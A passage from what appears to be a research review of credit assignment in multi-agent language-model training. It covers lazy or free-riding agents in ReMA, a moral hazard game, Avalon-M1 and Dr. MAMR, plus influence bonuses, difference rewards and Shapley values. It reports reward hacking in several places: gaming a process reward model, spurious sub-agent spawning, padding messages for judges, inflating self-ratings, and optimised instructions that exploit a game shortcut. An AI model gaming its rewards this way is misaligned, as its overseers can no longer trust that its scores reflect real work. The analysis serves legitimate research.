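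Another experiment used partners that always helped and varied the agent's share of the team's payoff. At a query cost of 0.10, the agent needed 45% of the payoff to break even. Across all costs, Sol never made a query when its share was just below the break-even point and always did when it was just above. But Fable made queries in 97.9% of the cases where querying reduced its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

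Opus also helped less in larger groups, with its query rate falling from 90.0% with two agents to 14.7% with ten. No Opus team of six or more agents succeeded. Sol still queried 96.0% of the time in groups of ten, and its teams succeeded in 68.9% of games, close to the 66.5% expected if ten agents each had an independent 96% chance of choosing correctly. So a larger team succeeds less often even when every agent still contributes, and its success rate alone doesn't show whether agents are free-riding.

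These models responded to payoffs they could read about while their weights stayed fixed, whereas ReMA's agents became lazy through changes to their weights. Malenfant did train some of the open-weight models, but not on the team's score. One method trained them to imitate scripted games in which agents helped each other. The reinforcement-learning method, RLOO, gave 0.85 of its reward for matching a prescribed action, 0.10 for the structure of the explanation and 0.05 for a readable action.

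Imitation raised the team success rate of SmolLM3-3B from 0.9% to 64.7%, while RLOO alone left it near its starting point. OLMo-7B rose from 1.2% to 38.8% with imitation followed by RLOO. Qwen3-0.6B learned through imitation to make queries 74.5% of the time, but its teams almost never succeeded because it rarely conveyed the information. The experiments show that training can teach models to help, but not what models would learn from the shared score, since no model's weights were trained on it.

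A method called GEPA came closer, because it optimised the models' instructions for the average game score. Between rounds, the model read scored records of its own games and rewrote its instructions. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The most valuable option in the game was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on this. An agent could take the next best option without needing its partner's warning.

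Malenfant then broke the regularity without changing the instructions. Team success fell to 12.5% when value no longer predicted safety, and to 0% when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. Muse with its original instructions still reached 89.1% and 100% in these versions, so the games remained solvable. The agents had stopped exchanging any information, which was not visible from their earlier perfect team score.

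The same optimisation didn't always stop the agent from helping. OLMo3.1-32B reached 91.1% team success while making queries 98.4% of the time. With Opus, three separate runs all reached 100%, although the agent always made queries in one run and almost never did in the other two. The two strategies therefore earned the same score on the original games. A modified method that compared each game with a replay in which the agent made no query restored querying in Muse and Opus.

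### Roles learned from one shared reward

A shared reward doesn't always produce idle agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of up to nine agents without estimating each agent's contribution. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, describe their roles and fire them. All agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. They share files and a message board, work in parallel, and can read one another's full records.

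Every token from every agent gets the same advantage, calculated from the team's total reward. Training ran for 200 steps on 147 kinds of task, including software development, finance, research and games. The time limit for each attempt rose from two hours to just over five. Many tasks gave partial rewards for progress, so a team that divided the work well could earn more before time ran out.

The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training. With the trained model, a team with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. The gains were largest on work that is easy to divide. On JobBench, a test of professional tasks, the score rose from 21.4% to 37.0%. On the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the team scored lower than the single agent, 41.6% to 48.3%.

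Much of the team's gain came from extra computation. On the benchmarks where the team was ahead, a single agent made to write as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight agents that never communicated, with a ninth run of the model choosing the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a third as long as the single agent with the longer output.

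Specialists also took on different roles. In software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%. Lead engineers made twice as many tool calls for production work as other specialists, who used more of their calls for coordination. The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%.

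None of these figures measures how many specialists were idle, since an offer of help may produce nothing and a review may repeat what everyone already knows. A rough check is the amount of code, which grew with the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so a team with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as a team with one. Idle specialists could explain this pattern, but so could fixed-size tasks, time spent on coordination, or the chief executive's own contribution, which doesn't grow with the team. Separating these explanations would require measuring each specialist's effect on the result.

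The training setup also provided some protection against inactivity by excluding attempts that earned nothing in several environments where a team could lose points. If four attempts score −2, −1, 0 and +1, the average is −0.5, so an attempt that scored 0 because nobody did anything would be above average, and training would reinforce it. Excluding that attempt prevents this, but doesn't affect an idle agent in a team that scores.

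Zarov and colleagues used another rule to make the model learn to work in teams, penalising teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. But this rewards hiring whether or not the specialists are needed, so a chief executive that needs three may hire eight and leave five with little to do.

Training on a shared reward also didn't make the model generally willing to contribute at its own expense. In a game where agents decide how much of their money to put into a common fund, average contributions were 81% after 100 training steps, 31% after 150, and about half by the end. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

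Zarov and colleagues cite precedents for Avalon-M1. In two StarCraft studies, by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022), agents trained only on the team's reward matched methods designed to assign individual credit. In hide-and-seek experiments by Baker and colleagues (2019), agents with shared weights and a team reward learned to divide the work. Kimi K2.5's developers instead trained only the coordinating agent and kept the others fixed, because they considered individual credit too ambiguous and training too unstable.

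### What separates the two outcomes

The three language-model systems differ in several ways that could matter:

| | ReMA | Moral hazard game | Avalon-M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2 | 2 in the main setting, up to 10 | Up to 9 |
| Reward | Fully shared | Partly individual | Fully shared |
| Price of contributing | None within the length limits | 0.45 in the main setting | Time before the deadline |
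| Can one agent succeed alone? | Yes, on many problems | Only by guessing the hidden fact | Often, but more slowly |
| Observed behaviour | Reasoning agent fell silent | Depended on the model, price and group size | Specialists took on roles; number of idle ones unknown |

Team size can't be the whole explanation, since laziness appeared in ReMA's team of two, while Avalon-M1 learned roles with up to nine agents. Larger teams do make the shared reward a noisier measure of each agent's contribution. Zarov and colleagues needed up to 900 groups of 16 attempts per training step to get a usable signal, and they doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. Sharing weights doesn't explain the difference either, because both ReMA and Avalon-M1 do it.

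A more promising explanation is that an agent becomes idle when the team can do without it. If the team needs the agent, attempts in which it is idle fail more often, so even a single team score discourages idleness. ReMA's meta-thinking agent had the whole question and ran on the same model as its partner. It could solve many problems alone, so the score often didn't depend on what the partner did.

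The results with Muse support this explanation. As long as only the partner could identify the unsafe option, the team had to share information to succeed reliably. Once the optimised instructions included a way to guess the unsafe option, the queries disappeared. The query penalty of 0.45 probably contributed, because dropping an unnecessary query also raised the score. In ReMA, an unnecessary reply carries no penalty, so the push towards silence should be weaker.

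Avalon-M1's deadline may have encouraged its specialists to contribute. Zarov and colleagues point out that a shared reward doesn't favor parallel work if a single agent can earn the same reward by working longer. With a time limit, a specialist that does useful work in parallel can raise the team's reward even if the chief executive could eventually have done everything itself. ReMA's agents take turns, so they can't save time this way.

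These comparisons can't establish the cause, because the systems also differ in model size, tasks and training method. A direct test would train the same two-agent team twice with the same reward and loss. In one run, the meta-thinking agent would receive the whole problem. In the other, only the reasoning agent would receive a number or condition needed for the answer. If the reasoning agent fell silent only in the first run, the cause would be that its partner could manage without it. If it fell silent in both, the next explanations to examine would be the loss, the model's ability and the stability of training.

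## Repairing the prompts, the loss and the turn-level rewards

Zhang and colleagues tried four repairs for ReMA's lazy reasoning agent: stricter prompts, a change to the loss, a bonus for influential turns, and a way for the agent to discard its earlier replies and start again. They tested the prompts separately and combined the other three repairs in Dr. MAMR. The prompts need almost no extra computation or data, and the other three need progressively more.

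### Stricter prompts

The new prompt instructed the meta-thinking agent not to focus on calculating the final answer, because a separate agent would do that. The reasoning agent's prompt grew from two sentences to a list of rules. The agent had to follow the given instruction precisely, reason step by step, offer a partial answer when unsure, and never send a blank or trivial reply.

With these prompts, the gap between the two agents' influence narrowed, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 74.4% to 75.6%. The untrained team had scored 75.0%, so the prompts more than made up for the accuracy lost in training. But the reasoning agent still had less influence than in the untrained team, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was relying on shortcuts.

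The rules do more to prevent blank replies than copying. They don't require the reasoning agent to check its partner's work, and telling it to follow instructions precisely may discourage checking. The rule for the meta-thinking agent looks more useful, because it leaves the calculation to its partner. Zhang and colleagues changed both prompts together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. They also don't say whether the agents trained with the new prompts or received them only for the test.

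A prompt could instead instruct the reasoning agent to recompute one of its partner's intermediate results before accepting it. This would target copying more directly, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Removing the turn normalisation

Dr. MAMR removes the factor 1/T from the training objective, where T is the number of turns in a rollout. A turn in a two-turn rollout then no longer gets three times the weight of a turn in a six-turn rollout. Each token in a reply of n tokens has a weight of 1/(G·n) instead of 1/(G·T·n), where G is the number of rollouts in the group. The change takes a line of code and no extra computation.

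However, a rollout's total weight now grows with its number of turns, so a six-turn rollout counts three times as much as a two-turn one. A few long rollouts can therefore dominate an update and make it noisier, which the division was meant to prevent. Long rollouts aren't favoured on average, because their failures also count for more.

### A bonus for influential turns

ReMA gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, so removing the division still leaves a blank reply with as much credit as a useful one. Dr. MAMR therefore adds two terms that can differ from turn to turn. For turn t in rollout i, the new advantage is

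$$A_{i,t} = \tilde{A}_{i} + 0.1\,\tilde{C}_{i,t} + 0.1\,\tilde{R}_{i,t}$$

Here Ã is the usual advantage from the final answer, C̃ is the turn's causal influence, and R̃ is a reward for restarts. Dr. MAMR standardises C̃ and R̃ across the rollouts, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. Zhang and colleagues kept both weights at 0.1 in every experiment because of the computation involved, and report that training was stable with these values.

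Suppose the code gives influential turns higher scores, whatever the sign in the printed formula. In a successful rollout with an advantage of +1, a blank reply one standard deviation below average in influence gets +0.9, and a calculation one standard deviation above gets +1.1. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, the blank reply gets −1.1 and the calculation gets −0.9. Over many rollouts, training slightly but steadily favors the calculation.

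The bonus matters most when all rollouts for a question get the same result. Their outcome advantages are then zero, so ReMA learns nothing from the question. Under Dr. MAMR, the influence term still applies and becomes the main signal, even if every answer was wrong. The bonus can also outweigh a small penalty. If 15 of 16 rollouts fail, each failed one has an advantage of about −0.26, and a turn whose influence is three standard deviations above average ends up with +0.04. Training then slightly reinforces that turn, even though its rollout failed.

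If the software reuses its results for the unchanged part of the conversation, calculating influence adds roughly one more pass over each rollout, plus the work of grouping similar turns. Zhang and colleagues call the method efficient but don't report how much longer training takes.

### Discarding earlier replies

If the repairs work, the agents exchange more messages, which could hurt their performance. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Laban and colleagues (2025), in which language models did worse when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The models probably make assumptions from the first pieces and then stick to those assumptions. A reasoning agent also receives its task in pieces, from the meta-thinking agent, and its early replies remain in the conversation when it writes later ones.

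Zhang and colleagues first tried changing the reasoning agent's prompt in a ReMA team, only for the test and without further training. If new instructions contradicted the agent's earlier assumptions or showed them to be incomplete, it was to write a special restart token, give its reason in one sentence and reconsider the problem.

On eight sets of problems, the team with this prompt did at least as well as the ordinary team with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rose by about 8% on AMC23 and OlympiadBench, two sets of competition problems. When each team had 16 attempts per problem and needed only one success, the new prompt helped on six of the eight sets. The gains were larger on harder problems and in longer conversations. But the prompt also told the agent to re-examine every earlier step when new information arrived, so the gains may have come from extra checking as well as from restarts.

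In Dr. MAMR, the agent learns to restart through training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, and the base model almost never restarted by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They had GPT-4o insert a few steps of misleading reasoning, followed by a restart, into the two-role conversations collected for ReMA. They then trained the model on the edited conversations for three epochs, or passes through the data.

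Restarts require the most resources of the four repairs because they need a second model to write the examples and a separate training stage. The examples also train the agent to restart after errors that someone inserted on purpose, and the agent's own errors may be harder to notice.

### How the restart reward works

The reward has to distinguish useful restarts from needless ones. When the reasoning agent restarts, the software hides all its replies from before the restart and calculates how this changes the probability of its final message, y_T:

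$$\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid \text{earlier replies hidden}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid \text{everything visible})$$

The meta-thinking agent's messages remain visible in both cases. The reward then depends on whether the final answer is correct:

| Final answer | Effect of hiding the earlier replies | Reward | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | More likely (Δ > 0) | +1 | The old replies stood in the way of the right answer |
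| Correct | Less likely (Δ < 0) | −1 | The old replies supported the right answer |
| Wrong | Less likely (Δ < 0) | +1 | The old replies supported the mistake |
| Wrong | More likely (Δ > 0) | −1 | The old replies made the mistake less likely |

The reward is 0 if Δ is zero or the turn contains no restart. A restart can therefore earn +1 in a rollout that fails, because discarding the old replies can be a good idea even if the new attempt also goes wrong.

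Zhang and colleagues illustrate restarts with the conversation about two parabolas and a circle. The parabolas, y² = 3x and y² = −3x, cross the circle x² + y² = 4, and the team has to find the area of the quadrilateral formed by the crossing points. The reasoning agent substitutes the first parabola into the circle and gets

$$x^2 + 3x - 4 = (x+4)(x-1) = 0$$

It rejects x = −4, which would make y² negative, and keeps x = 1, which gives the points (1, √3) and (1, −√3). The same method gives (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3) for the other parabola. The meta-thinking agent repeats the four points and suggests looking at the shape they form. The reasoning agent then restarts, writing that it will rethink from scratch, and lists the same four points again. The meta-thinking agent identifies a rectangle with sides 2 and 2√3 and correctly calculates its area as 4√3.

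The agent's first reply contained no mistakes, and the restarted reply added only labels for the points. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that the restart helped the agent recover from its earlier mistakes. The restarted reply is close to a copying turn by the definition used for lazy agents.

The reward might not have reflected this. The meta-thinking agent has just stated the final message, "4√3", so that message should be very likely whether or not the first reply is visible. Suppose its probability is 0.988 with the reply visible and 0.990 with it hidden. Then Δ is about 0.002, and the restart earns the full +1. If the probabilities were swapped, it would earn −1. The final message in a ReMA team often only restates an answer, so tiny differences like this could determine many restart rewards. Giving no reward unless Δ exceeds a threshold would prevent that.

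Standardisation can then make these rewards much larger. If 10 of 1,000 turns contain a restart and the other 990 count as zeros, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a reward of +1 becomes about 10. Multiplied by the weight of 0.1, it adds about 1 to the turn's advantage, as much as a correct answer does in a group where half the answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues say that turns without a restart get a default of 0, but not whether these zeros are included in the standard deviation. Anyone who reimplements the method should print the size of the final term instead of assuming that the small weight keeps it small.

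### Which parts of Dr. MAMR helped?

Zhang and colleagues trained three more 7-billion-parameter teams, each without one part of Dr. MAMR. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four test sets, with ReMA's results from the main experiment for comparison.

| Team | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With the turn normalisation put back | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
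| Without the influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 |

Every removal lowered the score on every test set. Removing the influence bonus lowered the average over the four sets the most, by 6.4 points. Restoring the turn normalisation lowered it by 5.1 points, and removing restarts lowered it by 2.8. The differences on AIME24 amount to one or two problems, so the consistent ranking on the other three sets is better evidence.

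The three drops add up to 14.3 points, but Dr. MAMR leads ReMA by only 9.1. If the parts worked independently, the two figures should be about equal. The parts may therefore strengthen one another. Longer conversations, for example, might give the agent more chances for a useful restart. But Zhang and colleagues report only one result per variant, so some of the difference could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing the division by turns reduces laziness without eliminating it. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because no team had only that change. The closest is the team without the influence bonus, which had no division but still had restarts. It scored 2.7 points more than ReMA on average, and the restart training could account for some of that. They also don't report influence or blank replies for the three variants. The table shows which parts raised test scores,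 but those parts may not have made the reasoning agent less lazy.

The supervised examples are another possible source of the gains. Zhang and colleagues say they started reinforcement learning from the base model in the main comparison, but they also say that the base model needed fine-tuning before it would restart. They thus seem to have fine-tuned Dr. MAMR's agents, but not ReMA's, on two-role conversations with corrected errors. A fair comparison would give ReMA the same fine-tuning and none of the new rewards. No other group seems to have published this comparison, a replication or a detailed criticism of Dr. MAMR.

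### Training stability

Training with Dr. MAMR also stayed stable, whereas ReMA's training collapsed after about 150 steps with 7-billion-parameter models and about 20 with 3-billion-parameter ones. With the larger models, Dr. MAMR's average training reward was clearly higher than ReMA's after 50 steps, long before ReMA's fell to zero.

The curves compare the complete method with ReMA, so they don't show which part of the method kept training stable. Fine-tuning could well explain the stability here too, because Wan and colleagues' main ReMA run also began with fine-tuning and lasted 500 steps without collapsing. They had trouble with other length limits, which suggests that fine-tuning isn't the only factor. Still, the main run shows that ReMA doesn't always collapse, even when nothing in its reward discourages laziness.

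### A failed attempt with process rewards

A process reward model is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution, so it could help with lazy agents by giving each turn its own score. Zhang and colleagues added the scores of an existing model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to ReMA's training, and the run collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the intended task, but they show no transcripts of this.

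The formula they print suggests another explanation. It adds the process score a to the turn-level ratio r, which measures how much the probability of a reply has changed since the rollout. One would expect it to add the score to the advantage. With the score in the ratio, and a clipping band from 0.8 to 1.2, the turn contributes

$$\min\big((r+a)\,\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(r+a,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

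At the first update, r is 1. If a good reply gets a process score of 0.9, r + a is 1.9, which is outside the band. In a successful rollout with an advantage of +1, the minimum of 1.9 and 1.2 is 1.2. Small changes to the weights don't affect this value, so training doesn't reinforce the reply. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, the minimum of −1.9 and −1.2 is −1.9, which still depends on r, so training makes the reply less probable.

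Under the printed formula, then, training would discourage well-scored replies in failed rollouts and never reinforce them in successful ones. This alone could make a run collapse. The formula may be a misprint for a version that changes the advantage, but if the code matched the printed formula, the experiment provides little evidence about process rewards in general.

Even a correct implementation might not reduce copying much, because a process reward model scores steps for correctness, not for whether they add anything. If the meta-thinking agent has already written a correct calculation and its partner repeats it, the repetition is also correct and can get a high score.

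### Rewarding activity

A reward for activity encourages the model to produce more of whatever the reward measures, whether or not it is useful. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives examples of agents writing longer messages to get higher scores from a judge, calling tools they don't need, or starting sub-agents that do no useful work. It also notes that every added reward creates another quantity to exploit, and that often only the task outcome is tied to ground truth.

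An experiment with single models shows that keeping a model active does not necessarily make its output good. In *ParaVT* (2026), models answer questions about videos and can call tools. Under ordinary GRPO, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 per rollout to zero by the seventh training step. A penalty for skipping tools kept the model calling them, but its score for following the required format stayed low.

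*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the same problem in a team. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, can split a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Training changes only the orchestrator. Without encouragement it tended towards "serial collapse", in which it does everything itself, much as ReMA's meta-thinking agent came to solve problems alone. The developers therefore rewarded it for starting sub-agents. That created an incentive for what they call spurious parallelism: starting many sub-agents without dividing the task in a meaningful way. Their full reward has three terms:

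$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards starting sub-agents, the second rewards sub-agents for completing their assigned subtasks, and the third measures success on the whole task. Because of the second term, the orchestrator gains less from starting sub-agents that achieve nothing, but it could still assign trivial subtasks. As a stronger protection, the developers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only success on the whole task counts.

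They also limit the team's critical steps, which measure how long a task takes when sub-agents work at the same time. Each stage counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose a task needs 30 steps of work. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it evenly among three sub-agents, the total is 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If one sub-agent gets 28 steps of work and the others get one each, the total is 29, which saves only one step. Adding 20 idle sub-agents to either team leaves the total unchanged, so the limit neither rewards nor penalises idle sub-agents.

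The report shows accuracy and parallelism rising together during training. It doesn't compare runs with and without the completion term or state how quickly the weights fell, so the contribution of each safeguard is unknown. *SwarmBench* (2026), a later benchmark, measured how many sub-agents different models ran at once and how much time this saved. Its results suggest that running more sub-agents still doesn't guarantee a greater benefit. Kimi K2.5 ran the most but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

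Dr. MAMR keeps its influence weight at 0.1 throughout training. Reducing it to zero towards the end, as Kimi's developers did, would limit how long the model can exploit the bonus. But ReMA's shared reward would then be the only signal again, and laziness could return. Continuing to measure influence after the weight reaches zero would show whether laziness returns.

### Can a disruptive turn earn the influence bonus?

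A turn can change the partner's next message by helping or confusing the partner, and the influence score doesn't distinguish the two. If the reasoning agent replies "This approach is wrong, start again" to a correct solution, its partner may abandon the solution. The reply then gets a high influence score because it made the new attempt much more likely.

The loss of accuracy should discourage such replies, but the weight of 0.1 is large enough to offset a noticeable loss. On a question that the team gets right half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5, so a behaviour that lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points lowers the expected advantage by 0.10/0.5 = 0.2. If the same behaviour raises influence by two standard deviations, it earns a bonus of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which cancels the loss. On a question with a success rate of 90%, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the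 same bonus offsets a loss of 6 percentage points.

Indirect evidence suggests that influential messages can do harm. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that a significant share of correct answers turned into wrong ones when language models debated with one another. Those models received no bonus for influence, so the result shows that harmful influence is possible, but not that training with such a bonus would teach models to exert it.

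The closest experimental test comes from game-playing agents. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an influence bonus to several training methods for teams. To measure an agent's influence, they replaced its action with up to 64 alternatives and used a learned model of the game to predict where its teammates would end up after each one. The original action had a large influence if these predictions differed a lot from what would follow it.

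To avoid rewarding disruption, they multiplied this score c by a gate κ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$r^{\text{bonus}} = \lambda\,\kappa\,c$$

The gate is high when the team's prospects have just improved and low when they have worsened, so an agent that blocks a teammate earns little even if its influence is large.

In a game where agents chase prey, removing the gate reduced the final score from 57.6 to 47.3. In three StarCraft battles, the average win rate fell from 88.8% to 84.4%. This fits the concern that some influence is harmful, although the scores alone don't show how often agents disrupted one another. Even without the gate, the StarCraft teams won more often than teams with no influence bonus, which won 75.6% of the time.

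Measuring influence only on the next step lowered performance even more. With the gate still in place, the chase score was 41.8 and the StarCraft win rate was 82.5%. Dr. MAMR's score has both weaknesses, since it measures influence only on the next message and has no gate. The nearest equivalent in the experiments of Yu and colleagues is SCIC, an older method that rewards influence on the next step without checking whether that influence helped. Over six StarCraft maps, SCIC won 78.1% of battles on average, against 73.3% for the same kind of team without a bonus. On one map it did slightly worse than the team without a bonus, winning 80.3% against 81.4%.

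Dr. MAMR could apply the influence bonus only when the final answer is correct. This would stop it from reinforcing influential turns on questions where every rollout fails. A disruptive turn would still earn the bonus if the team recovered from it, so Dr. MAMR would also have to compare the partner's answer before and after the turn.

The same comparison can reveal disruption in any existing run. One would take the reasoning agent's most influential turns and count how often the meta-thinking agent changed a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one. If the right-to-wrong count grows during training, the bonus is probably rewarding disruption, even if the influence curves look good.

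## Paying each agent for its own effect on the result

Dr. MAMR's influence bonus rewards a turn for changing the partner's next message, even if the change is for the worse. A more direct approach, called counterfactual credit, estimates how the team would have done without the agent and rewards the agent for the difference. This approach is still rare for teams of language models. Of the 56 main credit-assignment methods that *From Reasoning to Agentic* found up to July 2026, only four are for several agents.

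### The result with and without an agent

The simplest form is the difference reward. If R is the team's result, agent i gets

$$D_i = R(\text{all agents}) - R(\text{all agents except } i)$$

Suppose a solver answers questions and is right 60% of the time. Its partner then reads each solution and gives the team's final answer. If the partner only copies, the team is also right 60% of the time, and the partner's average difference reward is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. If the partner checks the solution and the team reaches 75%, the partner's average difference reward is 0.15. Under a shared reward, the partner would average 0.60 for copying and 0.75 for checking.

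These are averages, and single rollouts can be much noisier. If the software keeps the solver's answer and ignores the partner's, a copying partner gets exactly 0 every time. If the software instead makes the solver answer the question again, the copying partner gets +1 whenever the first answer was right and the second wrong, which happens in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of rollouts. It gets −1 in another 24%. The average is still 0, but estimating it accurately takes many rollouts.

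One can also replace an agent's turn instead of removing it. Foerster and colleagues (2018) did this in COMA, a method for game-playing agents. It compares what the agent did with the average of everything it might have done, while the other agents' actions stay the same:

$$A_i = Q(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\, Q(a', a_{-i})$$

Here a_i is the agent's action, a_{−i} is the other agents' actions, π_i(a′) is the probability that agent i would choose a′, and Q is the expected result, which a second network learns to predict. If the partner in the example checks half the time and copies half the time, its average result is 67.5%. Checking then gets a credit of +0.075 and copying −0.075. But if the partner always copies, every alternative is also a copy, so the credit is 0 and training can't bring back checking, because the partner no longer tries it.

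Both methods subtract a number that doesn't depend on what the agent wrote in this rollout. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that such a subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that GRPO can subtract a group's average reward. This kind of credit can therefore make training less noisy, but it can't change which behaviour the team's reward favours on average.

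This limits what the difference reward can do about laziness. In the earlier example, a reasoning agent whose partner was right 90% of the time spoiled more answers than it repaired, which lowered the team's accuracy by 8.5 points. Its difference reward averages −0.085 for working and 0 for a blank, so a blank earns more, as it does under the shared reward. If this is why ReMA's reasoning agent began giving blank outputs, difference rewards wouldn't make it work again. They would help if blanks had spread by chance, because the blanks happened to appear in rollouts that the partner got right.

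### Shapley values and copied work

Difference rewards don't add up to the team's result. Suppose the partner can't answer without a solution to read. The team then scores 0 without the solver, so the solver's difference reward is 0.75 when the partner checks. The two rewards add up to 0.90, although the team scores only 0.75. A Shapley value avoids this by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. If v is the result of a given group, two agents have two possible orders, and agent i gets

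$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{j\})\big]$$

| | Partner copies | Partner checks |
|---|---|---|
| Team's accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Difference rewards (solver, partner) | 0.60, 0 | 0.75, 0.15 |
| Shapley values (solver, partner) | 0.60, 0 | 0.675, 0.075 |

For two agents, each agent's Shapley value is the average of what it achieves alone and its difference reward. This causes a problem when an agent can score well alone by copying, as one can work out from the method in He, Cai and colleagues' *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026). The method gives Shapley credit to members of a group that each report a list of findings. A group's value is the score of its combined list, counting duplicates once. The simpler alternatives are to reward each member for its own success or to give everyone the team's reward.

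Suppose there are three true findings, X, Y and Z, and the score is the share that the group reports. One member has reported X and Y. The second can either repeat X or report Z. The definitions give the second member these rewards:

| Credit rule | Repeats X | Reports Z | Gain from reporting Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own success | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Team reward | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
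| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Training responds to the last column. Rewarding own success gives the member no incentive to prefer the new finding, and the Shapley value gives it half the incentive that the team's reward does. The weaker incentive matters when new work is risky. If a search for Z succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise finds nothing, it earns an average Shapley value of 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13, while repeating X earns a certain 0.17. Under the team's reward, the search is still the better choice, averaging 0.80 against 0.67.

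The choice of score also affects what members report. He and colleagues prove that if the score is the share of true findings reported, any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, so members should report every guess. Under the F1 score, which also penalizes false claims, a claim helps only if its probability of being true exceeds half the current score, or 30% at an F1 of 0.6.

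### A Thinker and a Solver

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (CCPO; Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies difference rewards to a pair of language models. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers a mathematics question. For each question, CCPO samples four joint attempts and four solo attempts, in which the Solver sees only the question. The Thinker's raw credit is the result of a joint attempt minus the result of a solo attempt. CCPO rescales these differences and then, like GRPO, compares them within each question.

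That last step undoes most of the comparison. Suppose the joint attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the solo attempts score 1, 0, 1 and 0. The differences are 0, +1, −1 and 0. The first two joint attempts were both right, but only the second gets credit, because its solo counterpart failed. The solo attempts are independent of the joint ones, so another sample could give the credit to the first instead. On average over many samples, right attempts gain on wrong ones just as they would with the shared reward, so the solo results only add noise.

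If all four joint attempts are right, GRPO gives them no advantage. If two solo attempts are right and two are wrong, CCPO's differences between the joint and solo results are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it would reinforce two of the Thinker's messages and discourage the other two by chance. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result can reduce noise compared with a shared reward from which nothing is subtracted, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average.

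CCPO rewards the Solver with a weighted mix of the joint and solo results rather than a difference reward, because without the Solver there is no final answer. The weight on the joint result rises slowly with how useful the Thinker has been. It is 0.50 for a Thinker that adds nothing and, if the joint and solo results are independent, only about 0.56 for one that raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. The part of the reward based on the solo result encourages the Solver to manage alone, which would make the Thinker less necessary.

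On MATH500, CCPO beat the shared reward for all four models that Li and colleagues trained with GRPO, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. It also did better in 9 of 14 comparisons on other test sets. Results varied most on AMC23, where accuracy rose from 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 57.5% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. With another optimiser, GSPO, the MATH500 score rose from 57.8% to 59.2% for one model and fell from 87.0% to 84.4% for another. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

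They also removed the Thinker after training to see whether the Solver still used its messages:

| Model | MATH500 with Thinker | Without Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 76.0% |

The Thinkers helped, but added only 1.4 to 1.6 points with the larger models. The table has no results for teams trained with the shared reward, so it doesn't show whether CCPO made the Thinkers contribute more.

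The same paper describes SEPO, a method that takes less compute, in which each agent rates its own contribution and its partner's. These ratings can shift a reward of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2. With GSPO, SEPO matched or beat the shared reward on most test sets. However, agents could learn to inflate their ratings.

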